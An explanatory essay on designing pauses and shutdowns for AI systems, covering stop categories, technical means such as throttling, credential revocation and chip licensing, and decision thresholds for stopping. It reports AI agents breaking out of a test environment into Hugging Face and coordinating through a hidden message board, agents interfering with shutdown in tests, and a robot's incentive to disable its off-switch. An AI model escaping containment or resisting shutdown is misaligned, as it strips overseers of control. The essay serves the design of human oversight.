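# Cheap pauses and costly-to-reverse shutdowns as controls on AI systems

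## What separates a pause from a shutdown

A stop is any deliberate interruption of an AI system's running, training or availability. Operators sometimes have to stop a system to check an alarm, contain damage, obey an order or wait for a safeguard that isn't ready. Stops range from trivial to nearly impossible to undo, which affects who will dare to trigger one, how much harm a mistaken stop does, and whether the people harmed by mistakes leave the mechanism switched on. A pause is a stop designed so that operators can lift it quickly, with little effort or expense, and with the system's state (its memory, settings and unfinished work) intact. A costly-to-reverse stop takes a lot of time, money or permission to undo, or leaves nothing to restore.

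Suppose a monitoring program flags something odd in a test run at an AI laboratory, and an engineer freezes the run. Colleagues read the logs for half an hour and find a harmless bug, and the run resumes from the step it had reached. The laboratory has lost thirty minutes of computing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a similar rule, but the work keeps running during the check, and the company expects staff to pause it if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

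On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer, because the US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 became available to the general public again on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Throwing the switch was easy in both cases. Something else accounted for the nineteen days, and identifying it requires looking at each step of a stop separately.

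### The parts of a stop

Any stop has four:

1. The trigger: an alarm, a test result, an order from outside, or somebody's judgment that things look wrong.
2. The authority: who may act on the trigger, and whose agreement they need first.
3. The action: what the operator interrupts, and how abruptly.
4. The restart: who may let the system run again, and what somebody has to show them beforehand. That requirement is the restart condition.

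The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a kill switch is only a device and that institutions have to organise the practice of stopping. Perez divides that practice into four elements: the technical means, the authority to act, the evidence that justifies acting, and the question of whose knowledge counts. Perez treats reopening as something to calibrate against these elements, but a comparison of pauses and shutdowns should consider it separately, because much of the difficulty of a shutdown arises there. The question of whose knowledge counts then comes up both when someone wants to stop the system and when someone wants to restart it.

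The parts of a stop can fail separately, so one that is simple, open to anyone and easy to undo can still go unused. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, Perez recounts, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Everyone present had the authority to stop the escalator, and the button was nearby. The part that failed was the trigger, which depended on a passer-by connecting the man on the steps with the button beside them.

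### Reversibility comes in degrees

Nearly all the stops worth analyzing fall between fully reversible and fully irreversible. Where a stop falls depends on how long the system takes to restore, how much money is lost, what state or evidence is destroyed, and what permissions are needed to resume.

The useful measure is time to restore, which is the delay between wanting the system back and having it back, rather than how long it was stopped. A machine that has stood idle for a year because nobody needed it, but starts in a minute, has a restore time of one minute.

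How much money a stop costs depends heavily on the fallback, meaning the older model, manual process or other system that does the work in the meantime. Anthropic kept its other models running throughout the June withdrawal, so customers could return to those. The same withdrawal by a company with a single product would have been far more expensive for everybody, even if the mechanism for switching the model off were identical.

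The loss of a system's state is harder to assess, since someone may want that state destroyed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for their hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before the break-in, they had been leaving one another messages on an internal server meant for software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the server failed in early July, and the company's security team inadvertently wiped the message board when rebuilding it. The team did not yet understand what the board was, and agents had built a new one by 8 July. The wipe disrupted the agents' messaging for a few days at most. It also removed the live copy of messages that investigators would soon badly want to read, though enough survived elsewhere for OpenAI to date the first message to 12 May.

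After the break-in, the company treated the model chiefly responsible differently and quarantined its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Quarantine keeps a model out of use but available for study. Deleting the weights would have gone further, which is sometimes right, for instance when an operator fears that someone will steal them or run the model again.

People overlook permission as a measure, and it explains the nineteen days. Anthropic could have restored access about as easily as it had removed it. But the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the company at first had no stated condition to meet and had to work out with officials what would satisfy them. Perez found the same gap in the law generally, with none of forty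 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam giving a complete account of when a stopped system may run again.

These measures can't be combined into a single score, because a stop can do well on three of them and terribly on the fourth, and the worst result tends to determine whether it is a pause or a shutdown. For example, a system can be switched off in a second, at no cost and with no data lost, but it will stay off permanently if resuming requires a signature that nobody has the authority to give.

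### Abrupt and controlled stops in machinery

Engineers who build industrial machines have thought about the difference between a pause and a shutdown for much longer than AI developers have, and their terms are more exact. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop, which Elektor's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots* describes. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop uses the machine's power to bring it to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

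In a category 0 stop, which is uncontrolled, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stands still. After a category 2 stop, the arm still has power and is ready to continue, so this category is the closest to a pause.

Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when one of its robot arms exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. A controlled stop needs a working controller, so it may not work when the controller itself has failed. Much the same applies to AI. Telling an agent to save its work and finish tidily works only if the agent cooperates, and an operator who suspects the agent of working against its instructions should not rely on that. This is a serious argument for harsher stops, even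 when a pause would be less disruptive.

How abruptly a system stops and how hard the stop is to reverse are different properties, though they often occur together. The robot maker ABB prefers controlled stops in its manual because they reduce wear on the robot and the steps needed to resume production. But a machine can be working again within minutes of having its power cut. After one of ABB's safety stops, which disconnects the motors, the operator only has to restore motor power. A gradual shutdown can also be permanent, as when a service is wound down over a month and never restored.

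The International Organization for Standardization's emergency stop standard, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), allows only stop categories 0 and 1. This excludes the option that leaves the power on, which is the easiest to undo. The European Union's Machinery Regulation does recognise an "operational stop" that leaves the energy supply connected, provided that the stopped state is monitored and maintained.

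Two other rules in the ISO standard matter a good deal for AI. The first is that releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. It only makes a restart possible, and someone then has to start the machine deliberately. AI operators could copy this separation between ending a stop and restarting with almost no effort. The second is that the emergency stop must be designed so that the decision to press it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". Someone who sees a hand in the rollers should not have to estimate lost output before pressing the button.

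That second rule is very hard to satisfy for a model with hundreds of millions of users. Someone must deal with the consequences in advance by providing a fallback, making the stop easy to undo, or agreeing that nobody will be punished for a reasonable mistake. Otherwise, the person deciding whether to stop the model will weigh the effects regardless of their instructions.

Both ISO and the European Union also treat the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, never a replacement. A last-resort control for AI is likewise a stop that operators keep for cases in which the ordinary safeguards have failed. The comparison with machinery is limited because, as Perez observes, a train resists stopping only through its momentum, while a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it.

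### Two meanings of "tripwire"

A tripwire is a condition, fixed in advance, that is meant to trigger a stop when it occurs, either automatically or by giving someone a duty to act. A stock market circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move past a set limit, is an automatic tripwire. In AI the word has two quite different uses, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments about tripwires.

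A tripwire can be a detector that watches a running system. OpenAI includes "deception-based tripwires" among the detection methods it is adding after the Hugging Face break-in. In computer security, these are usually decoys, such as a planted password that no legitimate process has reason to access. Any access therefore indicates a problem and quickly alerts staff.

A tripwire can also be a capability threshold. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) uses the word for an ability that could pose a catastrophic risk and so obliges the developer to act. Tripwires are used in "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. Karnofsky's candidates include the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon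 of mass destruction, and the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. Karnofsky dates the first major discussion of such thresholds to late 2023. A developer that publishes a promise to halt training or deployment under stated conditions has made a pause commitment, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the early frameworks of this type.

Strictly, crossing one of Karnofsky's thresholds calls for protections first. The stop comes in only if the protections aren't ready.

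The two kinds of tripwire suit different stops. A detector reacts to something a particular run has just done, and half an hour may be plenty of time to find out whether it mattered. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do wherever people use it. Pausing the model for half an hour achieves nothing, because it will be just as capable afterwards, so a useful stop has to last until the protections exist, which could take months. Karnofsky reserves tripwires for risks that would be slow or expensive to remove, because developers can take quick and cheap measures without a commitment. The threats he selects carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.

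It is also much harder to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold than whether it has used a decoy password. Karnofsky proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run, such as having the model coach an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that fails easier tests would presumably fail this one too, which is reassuring. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but no practical test could settle the matter, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should act as though the danger may well be real. This means accepting that some stops will prove unnecessary.

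### False triggers and missed triggers

A false trigger is a stop that occurs when the danger it guards against is absent. A missed trigger is a failure to stop when that danger is present.

A false alarm becomes a false trigger only when it stops the work. If staff look into an alert and dismiss it while the work continues, it has only taken some of their attention. A trigger can also be missed even when the alarm is correct. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June 2026, and responders traced it to agents that were using the improvised message board to move through the network. The failure came when the on-call staff, who had the authority to act on the warning, decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Two weeks later the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's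 servers.

People often learn only later whether a stop was well judged or a false trigger, and sometimes they never find out. A stop that works prevents the harm that would have justified it, so a well-judged stop and a false trigger can look identical from outside. The parties may also disagree. Anthropic maintained that other public models could also find the flaws Fable 5 had found, which would make the June withdrawal a false trigger, while the government had acted on the view that the danger was real.

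### A pause that nobody lifts

An operator could pause a system, save everything, keep the hardware reserved, and never turn it back on. The design of the pause would be unchanged, but the system's users would call it a shutdown, with some justification.

Whether a stop is a pause or a shutdown depends on what would happen if someone asked for the system back tomorrow. If a restart condition exists but nobody has been able to meet it, the stop is still a pause. Its length then reflects the danger, or at least the difficulty of ruling the danger out, as its designers intended. If nobody ever set a restart condition, the stop was hard to reverse from the start, even if the switch is easy to use and the saved files are safe. A pause can also gradually turn into a shutdown without anyone deciding to make it permanent. It becomes harder to end each month as engineers move to other projects, other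 work takes over the hardware, customers get used to the fallback, and the surrounding software changes until the saved model no longer works with it.

In late August 2026 OpenAI reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, "remains on hold". Because the run was only planned, there may have been no interrupted state to restore, and "postponement" might be a better word than "pause". The company said it wanted to do smaller-scale training and tests, and to gather more evidence that its models behave as intended, before going ahead. It did not say when the run would start or how much evidence would be enough.

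The lack of a fixed restart date is a problem for anyone trying to plan around the run. But with a fixed date, the run could have restarted whatever the tests had found. When nobody yet understands the fault, it is safer to make the restart depend on a finding than on a date, provided that an identified person can declare the condition met. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

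## The technical means of stopping an AI system and what each costs to undo

Rules about who may stop a system are of little use unless engineers have already built the means of stopping it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early inventory of those means for models that customers are already using, ranging from a cap on prompts per hour to the physical destruction of equipment. It advises developers to set a low threshold for the mild measures and a high one for shutdown, so that a developer who is only fairly worried has a proportionate response. The AI Kill Switch Act also uses graduated measures.

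### Restricting a model that stays in service

Throttling caps the number of requests a model will accept in a given time. An operator can impose a cap in minutes and lift it just as fast. Users wait longer, and programs that send requests in bulk may fail. Throttling helps against harms that require many requests, such as a flood of phishing emails, but does almost nothing to stop a user who needs only one dangerous answer.

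Even a stop this mild can last a long time. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a network of AI agents is stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The developer caps prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It could lift the cap immediately, but it keeps the other customers under it for several months while it identifies the attackers and puts other restrictions in place.

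An operator can also switch off one tool or capability, such as a model's access to the web or customers' ability to retrain it on their own data. This breaks only the products that rely on that feature, and it is easy to turn a tool back on. Removing an ability from the model itself is harder because it requires more training and then testing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, only steers a model away from dangerous outputs and leaves the underlying ability in place.

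Suspending an account or a session (one continuous stretch of work by a user or agent) is narrower still, and a mistaken suspension hurts only one customer. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. But narrow stops require the operator to know where the trouble is, and suspending one agent does very little when forty are working together.

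### Taking a model out of service

When the fault is in the model itself, the operator can send its traffic to an earlier version. This takes minutes if the earlier model is already running on servers with spare capacity. Otherwise, the operator has to find hardware for it first. Customers lose whatever the newer model did better, and some of their software will break, for instance because it sends prompts too long for the older model to accept.

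The older model may have the same fault. In another of the invented scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The developer shuts it down and does not bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether the earlier models could do the same.

Inference is running a trained model to produce answers, and stopping all of it takes the model away from everyone. An operator can refuse new requests almost at once, but clearing work in progress takes longer because a powerful system runs on many computers and can't be switched off at a single point. The main problem is agents stopped in the middle of a job. If an agent has moved half a company's records from one database to another, stopping it leaves both databases incomplete. Stopping also can't reverse anything an agent has already done, such as sending an email or publishing a password.

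Programs that an agent has started on other people's computers will keep running after the agent is stopped. Revoking credentials, the passwords and keys that let software into other systems, can shut an agent out even when the operator can't find every copy of it. Revocation is quick, but repairs can take days, because people and ordinary software may depend on the same credentials and someone has to install replacements everywhere. An operator who gives each agent its own credentials avoids most of that work.

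A stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation, because some agents have interfered with shutdown in tests. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) lists self-preservation among the warning signs in advanced models. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a theoretical reason to expect such behavior. It models a robot that can disable the switch a human would use to turn it off. If the robot takes its goal as given, it has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational, since an imperfect human might press it at the wrong moment. A robot that is unsure of its goal, and treats the human's choice as information about that goal, has a reason to leave the switch alone. Designers may try to build in that uncertainty, but an operator in an emergency has no time to check whether they succeeded.

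### Halting a training run

Training programs periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training from that point. If engineers stop a run abruptly, they lose the work done since the last checkpoint. Saving a new one just before stopping avoids almost all of that loss.

Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips, each costing two dollars an hour, and saves a checkpoint every half hour. An abrupt stop wastes at most 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000. Leaving the chips idle costs $20,000 an hour, or nearly half a million dollars a day, unless the laboratory uses them for other work. On these figures, the total cost depends far more on how long the investigation lasts than on how suddenly the run stopped.

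A checkpoint saves a model's faults along with everything else. If a model has been learning to deceive people for a week of training, the engineers have to find a checkpoint from before that started, and they may not be able to tell when it did. Going back to it means writing off more than $3 million of computing.

Halting a training run also leaves finished models in use. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set amount of computation. This could prevent new dangerous models but would do little about existing ones. They expect regulators to have to keep revising the limit, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

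### Chips that need permission to keep running

A government may want to stop computing in a data centre that it can't enter or even locate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a way to do this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Each AI chip would contain a security module that blocks the chip unless it has a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS mainly had smuggled chips in mind. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

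*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licensing scheme that could work on existing chips after an update to their built-in software. Each licence is a small signed file that allows a specific chip a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup>, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The chip counts down as it runs. At zero, it checks for another unused licence and stops computing if there is none.

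Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tougher design, which would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks through each new chip. Each block does a small job that the chip can't do without, and stops when its allowance runs out. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs a reply valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an NVIDIA H100 AI chip.

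Petrie uses the term "deadman's switch" for a chip that stops unless its license is renewed. The licensing authority can stop such a chip by withholding the renewal, even if the chip is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place, where an "off" signal couldn't reliably reach it. But chips also stop if the authority breaks down.

If the licence server fails, little changes at first because chips still have some allowance left. A chip that restarts can't resume work, however, because under the 2025 design every block starts with no allowance when the power comes on. The 2024 design reduces this problem by letting a chip store several licences. The remaining chips run out at different times, depending on when they last renewed. A large training run usually needs all its chips, so it stalls when the first few stop. Eventually the whole fleet is idle, including chips that were doing nothing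 dangerous.

Petrie proposes making licences last long enough, perhaps several days, for technicians to restore the connection. If they couldn't restore it in time, they could send requests and licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices. Recovery would still be slow. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and every block renewing its licence twice a day, which makes two billion licences daily. If every licence had expired, a server built to issue only that many a day would need at least twelve hours to renew them all.

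Losing the authority's signing keys would be much worse. The matching public keys are part of the chips' circuitry and couldn't be replaced, so the chips would never run again. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups of the signing keys in several locations. The switch would also be an obvious target. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how to protect such infrastructure from hackers and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut off other AI systems.

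Longer licences let chips keep running through an accidental failure, but they also delay a deliberate stop. Daily licences would let the authority idle a fleet in about a day. With monthly licences, which Petrie suggests for one of the backup designs, a dangerous run could continue for weeks. Stored licences involve the same trade-off, so Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

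Commercial licence servers already exist, and NVIDIA's system restricts unlicensed use gradually. Under NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual GPU (a share of a physical chip that software treats as a separate chip) starts at full capability without a licence, then loses performance in steps after 20 minutes and 24 hours. The restrictions in NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* include disabling CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use NVIDIA's chips, and they lift once the virtual GPU gets a licence. A vendor collecting fees can give customers a day's grace, but a regulator trying to stop a dangerous run may not be able to wait that long.

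Chip-based controls may still be a long way off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives them its lowest rating for technological readiness, reserved for measures without a working prototype, and gives data-centre controls its highest. Petrie had guessed that a proof of concept in firmware would take only three months, so the licence mechanism itself is probably the easy part. Making it withstand determined attackers is harder, and new chips take years to design, manufacture and install in place of old ones.

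### Destroying weights and cutting power

Deleting a model's weights takes minutes once someone has found all the copies, but backups may be stored in several places and partner companies may have more copies. After deletion, the developer can only train a new model, which costs about as much as the first and won't behave in quite the same way. Deletion also destroys evidence, so quarantine usually makes more sense unless the developer fears theft or a court has ordered the deletion. OpenAI chose quarantine after the Hugging Face break-in.

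Cutting the power to a data centre works even when the software controls have failed. It also erases everything in the machines' memory, including the work of other customers in the same building. Engineers then have to restart the machines, check for damaged files and reload the models. Disconnecting the network is often better if the aim is to keep the AI from reaching anything outside, because the machines keep running and investigators can still examine their memory.

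The table compares the ten steps. The times assume that the operator has prepared, and could be far longer otherwise.

| Stop | What it interrupts | Time to take effect | What the operator or users lose | How to undo it | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | High-volume use | Minutes | Speed and bulk jobs | Lift the cap | Harms that need few requests |
| Disabling a tool or capability | One feature | Minutes for a tool, longer for retraining | Products that rely on the feature | Switch it on or restore the earlier version | Harm through other features |
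| Suspending an account or session | One user or agent | Seconds | That user's unfinished work | Restore access | Other accounts and agents |
| Reverting to an earlier model | The newest model | Minutes if the old one is running | Newer abilities and some compatibility | Send traffic back | Faults that both models share |
| Stopping all inference | Every use of the model | Minutes | The whole service and agents' half-done jobs | Reopen access in stages | Past actions and copied weights |
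| Revoking credentials | Access to other systems | Minutes | Other software using the same credentials | Issue and install new ones | Stolen data and unknown credentials |
| Halting a training run | Further training | Minutes | Work since the last checkpoint and idle chip time | Resume from a checkpoint | Finished models |
| Withdrawing chip licences | All computing on those chips | Days, as licences expire | Harmless jobs along with dangerous ones | Issue new licences | Chips without the mechanism |
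| Destroying weights | The model, permanently | Minutes to days | The model and evidence about it | Train another model | Copies outside the operator's control |
| Cutting power or networks | A data centre or region | Seconds to minutes | Unsaved work if the power goes, and other customers' services | Reconnect, check and reload | Copies elsewhere |

Most of these steps stop working once someone has copied the weights or the developer has published them. O'Brien and colleagues make control over access a precondition for their framework. Authorities can still cut the power to a copy if they know where it is. Letting chip licences lapse could in principle stop a copy in an unknown location, but the authority would have to do this for every chip that might be running it.

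### An AI that has spread worldwide

According to Barnett and colleagues, shutting down an AI confined to data centres is fairly straightforward, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across many personal computers.

Vermeer (2025) examined that second case for the research organisation RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. The paper covers three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice against an AI that threatened a catastrophe.

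One way to stop an AI system is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, so nobody knows how many computers it would disable. The pulse could also severely damage the electricity grid, which would leave people less able to fight any AI system that survived. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

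Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still enormously harmful, because payments, public safety and industrial control systems depend on it. It might also be impossible, since the internet has more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks more vulnerable, because twelve organisations run its root servers and nine of them are based in the United States. But local copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the names. A successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

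The third measure is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to hunt it down. Vermeer thinks these options are relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. A program that hunts the rogue AI might need so much independence to succeed that it would become a second danger, and restrictions that kept it under human control might cause it to fail.

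Vermeer found none of the three reliable. Where the targets are known, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably do less damage than a nuclear pulse. The assessment deliberately left out such local measures, along with anything requiring lengthy negotiation, so it doesn't show that every response would fail. But it gives operators a strong reason to act while an AI is still in one place. That favours pauses, since people may be more willing to use them early, and also cutting the power immediately, whatever the consequences, when an operator has good grounds to think an AI is escaping.

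### How a fallback makes every stop cheaper

If stopping a model costs its customers $1 million an hour, and an older model can take over 80% of the work by value, the loss falls to $200,000 an hour. A false trigger therefore also costs 80% less.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks in advance, especially where an interruption could endanger people. They would write this requirement into contracts, and exempt emergency stops from guarantees of continuous service so that the guarantees don't push a developer into restarting a dangerous model. They also suggest keeping a list of essential customers who keep access when everyone else loses it, though these customers then remain exposed to the fault that prompted the stop. In their scenario, where a model hijacks requests, essential customers keep getting irrelevant answers to about 15% of their queries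 until the company shuts the model down completely.

Regulators could make fallbacks compulsory for critical services, as they do with backup power for hospitals. Without such a rule, developers may prepare too little, because they keep the profits from uninterrupted service while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. But a hospital generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, whereas an older model may do the job badly, and staff who used to do it by hand may have left. Dependence also grows as more customers use a model for more sensitive work, so a fallback that was adequate at launch may not be two years later.

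A fallback must also keep working despite whatever stopped the main system. If the licence server failed, an older model running on the same licensed chips would stop along with the newer one. For some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

### Rehearsing the stop and the restart

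Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set out who must be told of an emergency and when, then test these arrangements in regular exercises. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI should set off an emergency response, so people would have to decide this during the emergency.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it. The exercise tested how officials would reach a decision, but participants did not have to stop or restart a real system.

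In the hijacking scenario, the evidence becomes clear at five in the morning, when the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the security team consults the emergency plan and shuts the model down without further approval. A technical drill would test whether the team leader's account has permission to do that and whether the older model can handle the extra traffic.

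The most drastic stops are likely to be the least tested when somebody needs them. Operators can often practise stops that are easy to undo, for example by switching a small share of traffic to the fallback every month. They can rehearse deletion on a dummy model, but they can't practise recovering the real one, and no government will cut power to a region just to test its recovery.

The drill should continue until the system is working again, because some faults appear only on restart. For example, when someone forcibly powers off certain temporary virtual machines, their licences can stay checked out for seven days, and NVIDIA warns that the server may run out of licences for other machines. Shortening the licence borrowing period avoids the problem, but an operator has to know about this before the emergency.

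## Decision theory: when a stop is worth triggering and when it will be switched off

An operator who can stop a system still has to decide how much evidence justifies stopping it. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a simple rule for this, which meteorologists have long used to decide when a warning is worth acting on.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real and L the loss it would cause. A stop costs C and prevents a share s of that loss. An operator who carries on expects to lose pL. An operator who stops pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − s)L, the part that the stop fails to prevent. Stopping is the cheaper choice when C + p(1 − s)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

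p > C / (sL)

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the version in which acting prevents the whole loss to Aesop's shepherd boy. Each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work worth $10 apiece, or $60 in total. A wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could be false even if he follows this rule correctly.

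Suppose an operator runs an AI system that could cause $10 billion of damage, and a stop would prevent 80% of it. (These figures, and all later ones for this operator, are illustrative.) A pause costing $2 million is worth triggering when p, the probability that the danger is real, is above 0.00025, or one in 4,000. A withdrawal costing $2 billion is worth it only when p is above 0.25. If the operator always paused at exactly one in 4,000, there would be 3,999 false triggers on average for each real danger, and the operator would spend $8 billion on pauses to prevent $8 billion of damage.

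The comparison slightly favors the pause, since a short pause may prevent less of the loss than a withdrawal would. But if the pause prevented only 8% of the loss, its threshold would still be one in 400, a hundredth of the withdrawal's.

The size of the loss, L, matters more. Someone who puts L at $10 trillion should prefer to withdraw the model even if the chance of that loss is only one in 4,000. Many disputes about whether a drastic stop was an overreaction are probably disputes about L, even when they seem to be about the evidence.

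### How far an alarm should raise the odds

Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. In a million cases, it catches 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, because so many cases are harmless. Slightly less than 1% of its alarms (99 of 10,098) are therefore correct.

That is about 39 times the probability needed for the pause, and about a twenty-fifth of the probability needed for the withdrawal. For an alarm alone to justify a withdrawal, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% of harmless cases to about 0.03%. An alarm would still justify a pause if that rate rose to almost 40%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reached a similar conclusion about computer security, that false alarms limit a detector's performance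 when intrusions are rare.

Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested programs that look for agents following an attacker's planted instructions. One detector would rank a hijacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would produce 12.2 false alerts for each true one. In eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, so the published scores are a poor guide to how often an alert would be right in ordinary use. An alert from that detector would still justify our operator's pause, but not the withdrawal.

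Some monitors raise far fewer alarms. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing it. No real session triggered the highest severity level. Fewer than one session in 10,000 set off an alert, so false alarms must be at least that rare. But serious dangers may be much rarer. If one occurred in every ten million sessions, an alert would be right at most about once in a thousand times, which is enough to justify a pause but far from enough to justify a withdrawal.

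### Pausing to investigate

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

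A pause can play the part of the test. The operator pauses the system, investigates, and then either withdraws it or lets it resume. Suppose the investigation recognises 90% of real dangers and wrongly condemns 1% of harmless systems, and that no harm occurs while the system is paused. The expected costs are then:

| Probability of danger | Carry on | Pause and investigate | Withdraw at once |
|---|---|---|---|
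| 0.1% | $10 million | $27 million | $2.0 billion |
| 0.98% (after the alarm) | $98 million | $67 million | $2.0 billion |
| 30% | $3.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 90% | $9.0 billion | $4.1 billion | $3.8 billion |

Pausing to investigate has the lowest expected loss between about 0.4% and 77%. Below that range the operator should keep the system running, and above it the operator should withdraw the system without waiting.

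The lower limit is sixteen times the one-in-4,000 figure for the pause on its own. The simple rule assumed that a $2 million pause would itself prevent most of the loss, as it might if engineers could fix the fault in half an hour. If preventing the loss requires a withdrawal, the operator has to pay for that too, and the withdrawal will sometimes be a mistake. The simple rule therefore overstates the value of a pause, although the alarm still justifies one.

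The investigation's accuracy also matters. If it wrongly found 5% of harmless systems dangerous instead of 1%, an adverse finding after the alarm would raise the probability of danger to only about 15%. The operator shouldn't withdraw the system on that evidence, so the investigation would be a waste of money.

The operator's response to an alarm can matter more than the alarm's accuracy. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) consider monitors that restart an AI agent when it seems likely to fail. They show that if half of all attempts would fail if left alone, restarting on the alarms of a monitor with 90% accuracy lowers the agent's success rate by five percentage points when fresh attempts never succeed, and raises it by 35 when they succeed 80% of the time. In their trials with coding agents, one model appeared to gain 2.29 points from restarts, but the whole gain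 came from a single failed attempt. A second model lost 42.29 points.

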